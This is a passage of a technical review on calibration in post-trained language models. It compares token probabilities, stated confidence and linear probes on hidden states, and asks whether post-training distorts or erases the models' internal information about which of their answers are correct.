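# Calibrated Uncertainty in the Internal Representations of Aligned Language Models

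## The question and the measures used to answer it

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Good calibration lets people focus their checking on the doubtful answers. Models that companies have trained to act as assistants tend to be overconfident, both in how they word their answers and in the probabilities they assign. Many researchers have nonetheless reported that a small classifier applied to such a model's internal activations can identify answers that are likely to be wrong. If so, the training may have changed only how the model expresses uncertainty, or it may also have removed some of the information about which answers are doubtful, and it is harder than it looks to tell which has happened.

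### Base models, post-training, hidden states and probes

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so after an exam question it may write an answer or another exam question.

Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next and rewards the kinds of answers people favour. Post-training often also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The resulting model is called aligned, post-trained or, in many papers, "instruction-tuned". Users normally interact with it through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which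 words come from the user and which from the assistant.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. The model converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. The hidden states therefore contain everything the model has computed about the text so far, including much that never affects the next token.

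A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on those vectors while the language model itself stays unchanged. To build one for correctness, the researcher puts some thousands of questions to the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token (the last token of the answer, say), marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier to predict the mark. The commonest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the products and squashes the sum into a probability:

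$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A linear probe's score on questions not used to fit it shows how much information about correctness a linear rule can recover at a given point in the network.

### Three places to read a model's uncertainty

The first place to look for a model's uncertainty is its token probabilities. A researcher can read off the probability of each answer letter on a multiple-choice question, or combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens on an open question. Some companies do not release these probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) worked around this by asking each question ten times and taking the share of samples that agreed with the most common answer. That share measures how consistent the model's answers are, which does not guarantee that they are correct.

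Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "likely". It is generated text, so post-training shapes it like any other text. In a hybrid method, usually called P(True), researchers ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the token "true" in its reply.

Hidden states are the third place to look for uncertainty, and the only one that needs a probe. Reading them also requires access to the model's internals, which *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) names as the main practical limit on such methods. Outsiders can therefore probe models with public weights, but few of the strongest commercial ones.

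These ways of reading a model's confidence can give different results for the same model, so a finding of overconfidence applies only to the one used. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for the sampled probabilities and 0.07 for a percentage the model stated with its answer.

### Overconfidence after post-training

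Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) give the cleanest recent demonstration in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models have 4 to 70 billion parameters, and both their base and post-trained versions are public. They ran the post-trained versions both with and without the chat template, which separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the format.

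Post-training made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat template, and 0.22 with it, so training accounts for most of the increase and the template for the rest. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Calibration worsened by a similar amount or more in other matched pairs of base and post-trained models, with ECE rising as much as fifteenfold in *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

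Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether confidence depends on who appears to be giving the answer. They placed each of the four options in turn in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked the post-trained model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher in the assistant's position with all three methods of asking, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". They call this an ownership bias. Flattery of the user would have raised confidence in the user's position instead. A smaller run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found gaps of 8 to 22 points in the same direction.

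The confidences were also incoherent. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum ranged from 198% to 315% in the assistant's position, depending on the method, and from 135% to 243% in the user's position.

The model's weights and the answer are the same in both ownership conditions, but the confidence changes. At least that part of the overconfidence has to do with how the model produces a confidence and cannot come from missing knowledge. It is less clear how far this conclusion extends. The wording of the question changes along with the frame (when the researchers ask for a percentage, they use "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other), and the user frame reduces the error without reliably restoring the base model's calibration.

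Several explanations of the overconfidence have been proposed. One is a bias in the reward models used for preference training. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that these reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of the quality of the answer.

For the newest commercial models, public evidence of this detail does not exist, and the nearest substitute is a record of how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, puts factual questions to models that are free to decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

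$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

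These figures measure behaviour. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, and the rate does not reflect how confident a model was when it did answer. A model could also have an excellent internal estimate of its chances and guess anyway, because its training rewarded guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. A model with a 59% rate could therefore have intact knowledge of what it does not know, or none.

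### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

To compute ECE, a researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$ the researcher takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

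$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. For a group of answers that share one confidence $f$ and have accuracy $p$, the Brier score is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term penalizes miscalibration. The second is small only when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong, so a forecaster can lower it only by giving right and wrong answers different confidences.

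That sorting ability is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its plainest definition is a probability. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $f^{+}$ and $f^{-}$:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f^{+} > f^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(f^{+} = f^{-})$$

Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. (The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is something else, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, and readers should not compare the two.)

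An invented example shows why one number is not enough. Two models each answer three groups of 100 questions, and both get 90% right in the first group, 60% in the second and 30% in the third. Model A states 99% confidence on the first group, 95% on the second and 90% on the third. Model B states 95% confidence on every question.

Model A's gaps are 0.09, 0.35 and 0.60, which average 0.35. Model B is right 60% of the time overall, and its gap is also 0.35, so the two models are equally badly calibrated by ECE.

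The models differ, however, in how well their confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Each model has 180 right answers and 120 wrong ones, which makes 21,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In Model A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 14,100 of those pairs, and the two tie in 5,400. Counting ties as half gives 16,800 out of 21,600, an AUROC of 0.78. In Model B, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

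| Forecast | Confidence on the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99%, 95%, 90% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Model B | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Model A, corrected | 90%, 60%, 30% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Model B, corrected | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A monotone correction changes the confidences but keeps their order. For Model A, the rule "read 99% as 90%, 95% as 60% and 90% as 30%" removes all the calibration error. For Model B, such a rule can only correct the average confidence, because the model gives the same confidence, 95%, to questions it will probably get right and questions it will probably get wrong. The correction does not change AUROC for either model, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

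Temperature scaling, a popular but restricted correction, raises all probabilities to one fitted power and renormalises them. With two outcomes, right and wrong, it cannot move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other, so correcting even Model A would require a more flexible rule.

The last row of the table shows a forecaster that always gives the overall success rate. Its ECE is zero, but its forecasts don't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Tian and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a system has perfect ECE if it guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence.

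In their P(True) test, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, so a quarter of the proposed answers were true. Giving every answer a constant 25% would have produced an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of Gemma 3 4B came close to those scores, with an ECE of 0.021 and a Brier score of 0.188. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.027 and a Brier score of 0.099. Gemma's ECE was slightly better than Llama's, but its Brier score was no better than the constant's, even though the same model picked the right option 49% of the time when it simply answered. Good calibration in a base model therefore doesn't prove that its P(True) can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

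### Distortion and erasure

A rise in ECE after post-training could mean that models have become like Model A or like Model B. If they are like Model A, their output confidences still tend to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, and a correction fitted on some graded questions will restore calibration. If they are like Model B, the output has lost that ranking, though the hidden states may still contain it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear separation between the confidences of correct and incorrect answers when they pooled their post-trained models, which suggests that real models can resemble Model B.

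Distortion is the hypothesis that post-training changes how a model expresses uncertainty while its internal information about correctness survives. Erasure is the rival hypothesis that post-training removes or weakens that information. Distortion has a good deal of support in the literature. For instance, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a series of hidden-state studies as suggesting that internal states can encode reliability information that the outputs do not express.

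Some cases fall between the pure ones. The information may survive in weaker form, move to another layer or another direction in the hidden state, or stay where it was while the model stops using it.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, have turned this into separate tests. They generated token sequences from artificial processes with two hidden variables, trained small networks to predict the sequences, and then post-trained the networks with objectives that depended on only one of the variables. Because they had written the processes themselves, they knew exactly what an ideal predictor would believe about the other variable at each step. They asked three things about it, always relative to the network before post-training:

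- whether a linear readout could still recover it from the hidden states;
- whether the network's decisions still changed when they exchanged one value of it for another;
- how much of the variation in the hidden states it took up.

Information is erased if the readout can no longer recover it. It is rerouted if the readout still recovers it but the model's decisions no longer respond to it, and rescaled if the only change is that it takes up less of the representation.

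Supervised fine-tuning reduced the sensitivity of decisions to the ignored variable to 15%, but the part of the variable that helps predict the next token stayed 98% as recoverable as before. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model reached the same reward, and the model continued to use the information. Erasing information took 50,000 steps of training with heavy weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight that the training objective does not maintain. Even then, training erased only information that neither the objective nor next-token prediction required.

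Li and colleagues also proved that a network can shrink the space a signal occupies by any factor without changing its outputs, so a signal becoming fainter is not evidence that it has been lost.

These results make distortion plausible but do not establish it for correctness. The transformers in the artificial worlds had four layers, and the correctness of a trivia answer is not a variable that anyone wrote into the training data. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between the information that can be recovered from open language models and the information the models use, but again for statistical patterns in the prompt, not the truth of answers.

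Applied to correctness, the hypotheses make different predictions for the main kinds of experiment:

| Hypothesis | Probe on the post-trained model | Probes on the base and post-trained versions | Intervention on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | AUROC well above 0.5, and above that of the model's stated confidence | Equal AUROC in both | Can make stated confidence rank answers better |
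| Complete erasure | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC falls to chance | Can raise or lower confidence overall, cannot improve the ranking |
| Information weakened | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC falls part of the way | Improves the ranking up to a lower ceiling |
| Information moved | Depends on the layer and token | A probe carried over from the base model fails, a newly fitted one works | Works only at the new location |

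The first column is the weakest test, although researchers run it most often. An AUROC of 0.75 on a post-trained model rules out complete erasure but is consistent with both distortion and weakening. The base model might have scored 0.75 or 0.90, and only measuring it on the same questions can decide between them. Even then, post-training changes which questions the model gets right, so the two probes may face tasks of different difficulty, which may explain part of any change in AUROC.

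Applying a probe trained on the base model to the aligned model, without refitting it, tests only whether the information still lies in the same direction. Its failure is evidence that the information was erased only if a new probe trained on the aligned model also fails.

An intervention can mislead by improving calibration without using any information about which answers are correct. Suppose a researcher adds a direction to the hidden states of Model B from the worked example, and its stated confidence drops from 95% to 60% on every question. ECE falls from 0.35 to zero, but the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To support distortion, an intervention has to lower confidence more on the wrong answers than on the right ones, which will show in AUROC but may not show in ECE.

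## Models trained to predict whether they know the answer

In July 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper that researchers studying internal uncertainty keep returning to. To test whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, they asked a model to judge an answer it had just given. They also trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Nearly all their results come from four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, so they describe what was possible before post-training.

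### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer, here one of its own samples, is true. It needs no training. When the prompt contained no worked examples from the task, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%, though they separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

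P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and the model produces it without seeing any particular answer. It comes from a self-knowledge head, an extra output added to the network. Kadavath and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They put a question to the model after ten solved examples and sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, which means drawing from the model's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them.
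2. They graded each answer, on trivia by comparing it with the reference answer as text.
3. They turned the grades into labels. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question entered the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know".
4. They trained the head to predict the label from the hidden state at the question's last token.
5. They updated the weights of the entire language model along with the head.

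For a question with a share $s$ of right answers, the average loss of a prediction $p$ is

$$L(p) = -\,s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = s$. The head therefore learns to predict a success rate, which is not always the same as knowledge. The paper credits Owain Evans with a counterexample: a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about 75% of the time by picking at random.

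The head takes only the question as input, so it gives every answer to that question the same score, whereas P(True) can rate one sampled answer above another.

On trivia questions held out from training, the 52-billion-parameter model's head was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then applied the trivia-trained head to other tasks and trained a second version on four tasks together. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

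| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

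The trivia-trained head's ranking generalized to other tasks better than its calibration did. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the head that had trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave nearly every question a low score, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Training on more tasks helped even on GSM8K, although the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there.

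The head also responded to relevant information in the prompt, although its training had never included prompts with such information. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. The head therefore does more than record which topics are hard or easy, but its score may still depend heavily on how difficult a question is for any model. Later control experiments examine this possibility.

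These results do not establish how post-training affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined a preference-trained model and found that a single temperature adjustment largely corrected its calibration, but they did not train a P(IK) head on it. They also warned that some of their methods might work less well on such models.

### Frozen features and low-rank updates

Since Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole network, their results cannot show how much of the head's success came from features the model already had. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three estimators to find out. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and about 20,000 graded answers drawn from a mix of question sets. All three estimators read the question together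 with the proposed answer:

- "Probe" is a small neural network that reads the last layer's hidden state while the language model stays frozen.
- "LoRA" uses the same small network, but training also changes the language model through low-rank updates.
- "LoRA + Prompt" makes the same kind of update and drops the extra network. The model reads a written question about whether the answer is correct and chooses between two tokens that stand for no and yes.

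Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

Kapoor and colleagues used rank 8, so $A$ has eight columns and $B$ has eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Although the correction has few parameters, it applies at every token, and the network can use it to compute things it did not compute before.

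The frozen probe beat the untrained methods on the multiple-choice version of MMLU. When the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, good performance required updating the weights, and LoRA + Prompt did best. The difference between the two methods was larger when the question format changed between training and testing. A probe trained on multiple choice transferred poorly to open answers, while LoRA + Prompt trained on multiple choice did better on open answers than a probe trained on open answers.

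The researchers trained the updates on sets of 200 to 20,000 graded examples. About 1,000 examples were enough to outperform the simpler baselines and were almost as useful as 20,000. The gains from extra data shrank after about 5,000.

Penalizing the model for moving away from its original predictions cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.702 to 0.716. Letting the model drift further therefore did not improve its ranking.

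Kapoor and colleagues attribute the gap between the frozen and updated estimators to a lack of information in the frozen features. That is probably too strong, because their probe used only the last layer, whose hidden state the model uses directly to predict the next token. A probe on an earlier layer might have closed part of the gap. The last layer may also have held the information in a form that a small network could not learn to extract from 20,000 examples.

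In another test, they replaced the models' answers in the training data with other, incorrect options but kept the original grades. The answers were now unrelated to the grades, so the estimator could learn only which questions tend to go wrong. LoRA + Prompt trained this way performed about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on the real answers. Much of what these estimators learn may therefore be which questions are difficult, but the best of them also took the answers' correctness into account.

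### Training a model to express its uncertainty

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to report its uncertainty, whereas a separate head leaves the model's own output unchanged. They compared stating a confidence between 0 and 1 after the answer with writing a marker in the middle of the reasoning wherever a step seemed unreliable. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper calls it "base" and "pretrained", but Meta had already post-trained it, so the paper's claims about pretrained structure are about an aligned model.

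For stated confidence $p$, the reward was $2p - p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit a single formula:

$$r = y - (p - y)^2$$

The model earns one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and in both cases loses the squared error of its confidence $p$, which is the Brier score of that answer. If its chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is $2qp - p^2$. This is highest at $p = q$, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

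A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when $q$ is below about 57%.

Training for stated confidence left accuracy almost unchanged, at 34.5% before and 35.8% after, while average confidence fell from 87% to 40%. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. (ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 at the start, so the figure of 0.383 is either too low or comes from a different set of answers.)

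By the test set out earlier for interventions, the training improved discrimination as well as calibration. Lower confidence alone would not account for these results, because a forecaster that always gave the model's accuracy as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.230, well above 0.166. Guo and colleagues also sampled several answers per question and compared stated confidence with the share that were right. The correlation rose from 0.18 before training to 0.52 after. On questions where the model stated at least 70% confidence, 24% of the sampled answers were right before training and 78% after.

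The marker also distinguished wrong answers from right ones, though less sharply. By the paper's counts, it appeared in 82% of the trained model's wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, averaged over the factual question sets.

Guo and colleagues then examined how much each kind of training had changed the hidden states at the tokens where the model reports its uncertainty. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of hidden states by checking whether the same examples lie close together in both, with a value of 1 meaning the geometry is identical. For stated confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer, while for the marker it fell steadily through the late layers. The weights had changed by similar amounts and in similar places in both models, so a smaller update cannot explain the difference. They conclude that confidence training sharpened an existing structure,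 while the marker required a new internal state.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and a correctness signal could be a small part of that variation. Suppose the original states vary along one direction, and training adds an entirely new signal, unrelated to the old one, with a tenth of its variance. Under the linear version of CKA the similarity would be

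$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

A curve near 1 could therefore appear even if the signal did not exist before training. The marker result has the opposite weakness, because late layers prepare the next token. They would have to change for the model to write a marker in new places, even if its information about correctness stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues also prove that a training step, treated as a reweighting of the model's possible responses, cannot create a response that previously had zero probability. But a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, including an appropriately low "20%" after each of its mistakes, so the theorem would hold equally well for a model with no information about its errors. The proof also treats each question separately, whereas the improvement on unseen questions has to come from something in the weights that applies across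 questions.

### Whether the information was there before training

If a model predicts its errors well after its weights are updated for that task, this shows that it can learn to predict them, but not whether it represented them beforehand. Even if post-training had removed every trace of a correctness signal from the model's hidden states but left its factual knowledge intact, training it on graded answers could teach it to recall what it knows and compare that with the proposed answer. The new estimator might perform very well, and its score would look the same as if training had recovered an old signal.

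*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) treats a low-rank adapter as a probe, on the hypothesis that small changes to frozen weights give the most direct access to what a model knows. This is reasonable for measuring what a model could do with a little help. It is less useful for distinguishing distortion from erasure, because an adapter that can alter each layer's computation may create a feature as easily as it reads one. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trains adapters and a linear head to predict the original model's accuracy. The adapted network can no longer answer questions and is in effect a second model that evaluates the first.

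A method that uses probes can also involve training the model's weights. *HARISSA* (2026), a system that checks the answers of small local models, first tunes a model with a head that predicts correctness, then discards the head and fits linear probes to the tuned model's hidden states. Fitting the probes does not change the model, but the earlier tuning has already shaped those hidden states to reveal correctness. The name P(IK) also covers different methods. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses it for a single linear layer, without retraining the whole network as Kadavath and colleagues did.

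#### Learning from few examples

The best argument that trained estimators use knowledge the model already had is that they need so few examples. A thousand right-or-wrong labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information, or 125 bytes. They cannot contain the facts needed to judge answers to thousands of other questions, so the estimator must get those facts from the model. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, relies on a similar idea. Hager and colleagues note that researchers in that field may test whether a model has really forgotten something by measuring how long it takes to relearn it.

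If a model quickly learns to predict whether it knows the answer, that is good evidence that it has kept the knowledge needed to judge correctness. It is much weaker evidence that the model also kept a ready-made signal of correctness. A thousand labels are plenty to teach a network a short procedure for comparing an answer with its own knowledge, or a rough list of subjects in which it does badly. Models can also learn to predict the mistakes of other models whose hidden states they have never seen, so a model can learn quickly without an internal record of its own errors.

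A thousand examples is few only compared with the number a model would need if it had lost the signal, and that comparison is missing. Researchers could estimate that number by training identical adapters on a base model and its aligned version, with 200, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and comparing the learning curves. If post-training had weakened the signal, the aligned version should need more examples or level off lower, after adjusting for any difference in which questions the two models get right.

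Kapoor and colleagues had suitable pairs of models but averaged their main results over them. They reported one pair separately, on 62 programming problems. LoRA + Prompt reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.70 for its instruction-tuned version. Erasure would lower the score in this way, but the original model solved only 17 of the problems and the instruction-tuned version 13, so a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

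#### Designs that leave the model unchanged

The direct way to avoid the problem is to keep the weights fixed. P(True) does this, since it only involves asking the model a question. A good score shows that the model can already use the information in its output, but a bad score shows little, because the information may be present and unused. A probe on frozen hidden states can find this information.

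Guo and colleagues ran a probe of this kind as a baseline, and it is more informative about distortion than their geometric analysis. They fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states of the unmodified Llama model just before it answered. On 1,100 questions, the probe flagged 86% of the wrong answers and, by calculation from the reported precision, 28% of the right ones. In the same comparison, the method trained with the uncertainty marker flagged 88% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. The two methods were tested on different sets of answers, 73% of them wrong for the probe and 53% for the trained method, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was available before the training with the marker.

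Hager and colleagues also leave the tested model unchanged. They damage a copy of it so that it makes mistakes on easy questions, using either unlearning or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They then fit a linear probe to the copy and apply it to the original. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a probe trained on a dropout copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.708 on the original model's answers, compared with 0.741 for a probe fitted to the original. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was much lower, at 0.100 compared with 0.455. Training on the damaged copy therefore improved calibration but not ranking. Since the probe reached 0.708 on the unaltered model, that model must already have contained information about whether its answers were correct.

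Neither experiment includes the base model from before post-training. A method from a related subject would add that comparison. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) studies whether models can identify a sentence that researchers have injected into their hidden states. It holds the weights fixed at each of a series of training checkpoints and compares a linear probe's identification of the sentence with the model's own answer. The same method could be applied to correctness at checkpoints before and after post-training, and would track what the hidden states contain separately from what the model reports.

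## Probes fitted to the hidden states of unmodified models

Most of the evidence that aligned models contain information about their errors that their outputs don't express comes from probes fitted to hidden states while the model's weights stay frozen. If the model were retrained, it would be unclear whether the information was already there or the retraining had added it.

### The standard procedure

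Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give a clear version of the usual procedure. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, which ranged from trivia and mathematics to working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each model and dataset, they did the following:

1. They put up to 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions to the model and let it answer at whatever length it liked.
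2. They graded the answers, mostly by checking whether the reference answer appeared before any wrong alternative, and left out refusals.
3. They saved a vector of activations from every layer at several token positions.
4. They fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and position on 80% of the training data, and used the other 20% to choose the layer.
5. They measured the chosen probe's AUROC on the test questions.

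The probe is a logistic regression. With $z_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, fitting it means choosing the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimize

$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

The second term penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, a probe could fit chance patterns in a few thousand training answers, because a hidden state in models of this size has about 4,096 numbers. A ridge probe keeps the penalty but replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared error $(z_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2$. It is quicker to fit, though its output can fall below 0 or above 1.

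When researchers sample several answers to each question, they also have to keep all the answers to one question together, in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test set by recognizing questions it was trained on.

### The choice of token

A hidden state reflects only the text up to its own token. At the last token of the question, the model has not yet written an answer, so a probe there gives every sampled answer the same score, as the P(IK) head does. At the end of a long response, the answer may have appeared several sentences earlier. Orgad and colleagues therefore also probed the "exact answer" tokens, whose replacement would change whether the response is right. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", these are the tokens of "Hartford". Where a simple text match could not find the exact answer, they used an instruction-tuned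 model to extract it.

These are their AUROC scores for the two instruction-tuned models:

| Method | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last token of exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
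| Lowest token score, whole response | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

For Mistral on trivia, probes on the same answers reach an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.85, depending on where the probe reads. A weak result at the last token may therefore mean only that the signal is stronger elsewhere. This matters especially when comparing a base model with its aligned version, because post-training changes how long responses are and how they end, so their last tokens may not be comparable.

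Output-based methods also work better when they use only the tokens of the exact answer, so much of a probe's apparent advantage can come from scoring the output over the wrong tokens. In Llama's maths answers, the lowest token score has an AUROC of 0.75 over the whole response and 0.89 over the exact answer, compared with 0.95 for the best probe.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, set a probe against the confidence that two post-trained reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning, stated in numbers. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token before the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions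 from each and ten responses per question. The probe did better on all 24 comparisons of ECE, AUROC and Brier score. (The two methods did not always cover the same responses. On NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, Qwen gave a usable confidence only 72% of the time.)

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied predictions about news events. Their main model, EF-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained further with reinforcement learning to make forecasts. They fitted probes that pool the hidden states across many tokens, and tested the best one on ten responses to each of 302 questions. They also fitted probes to two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training these models to forecast.

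| Study | Post-trained model | Questions | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.812 | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.705 | 0.078 | 0.436 |
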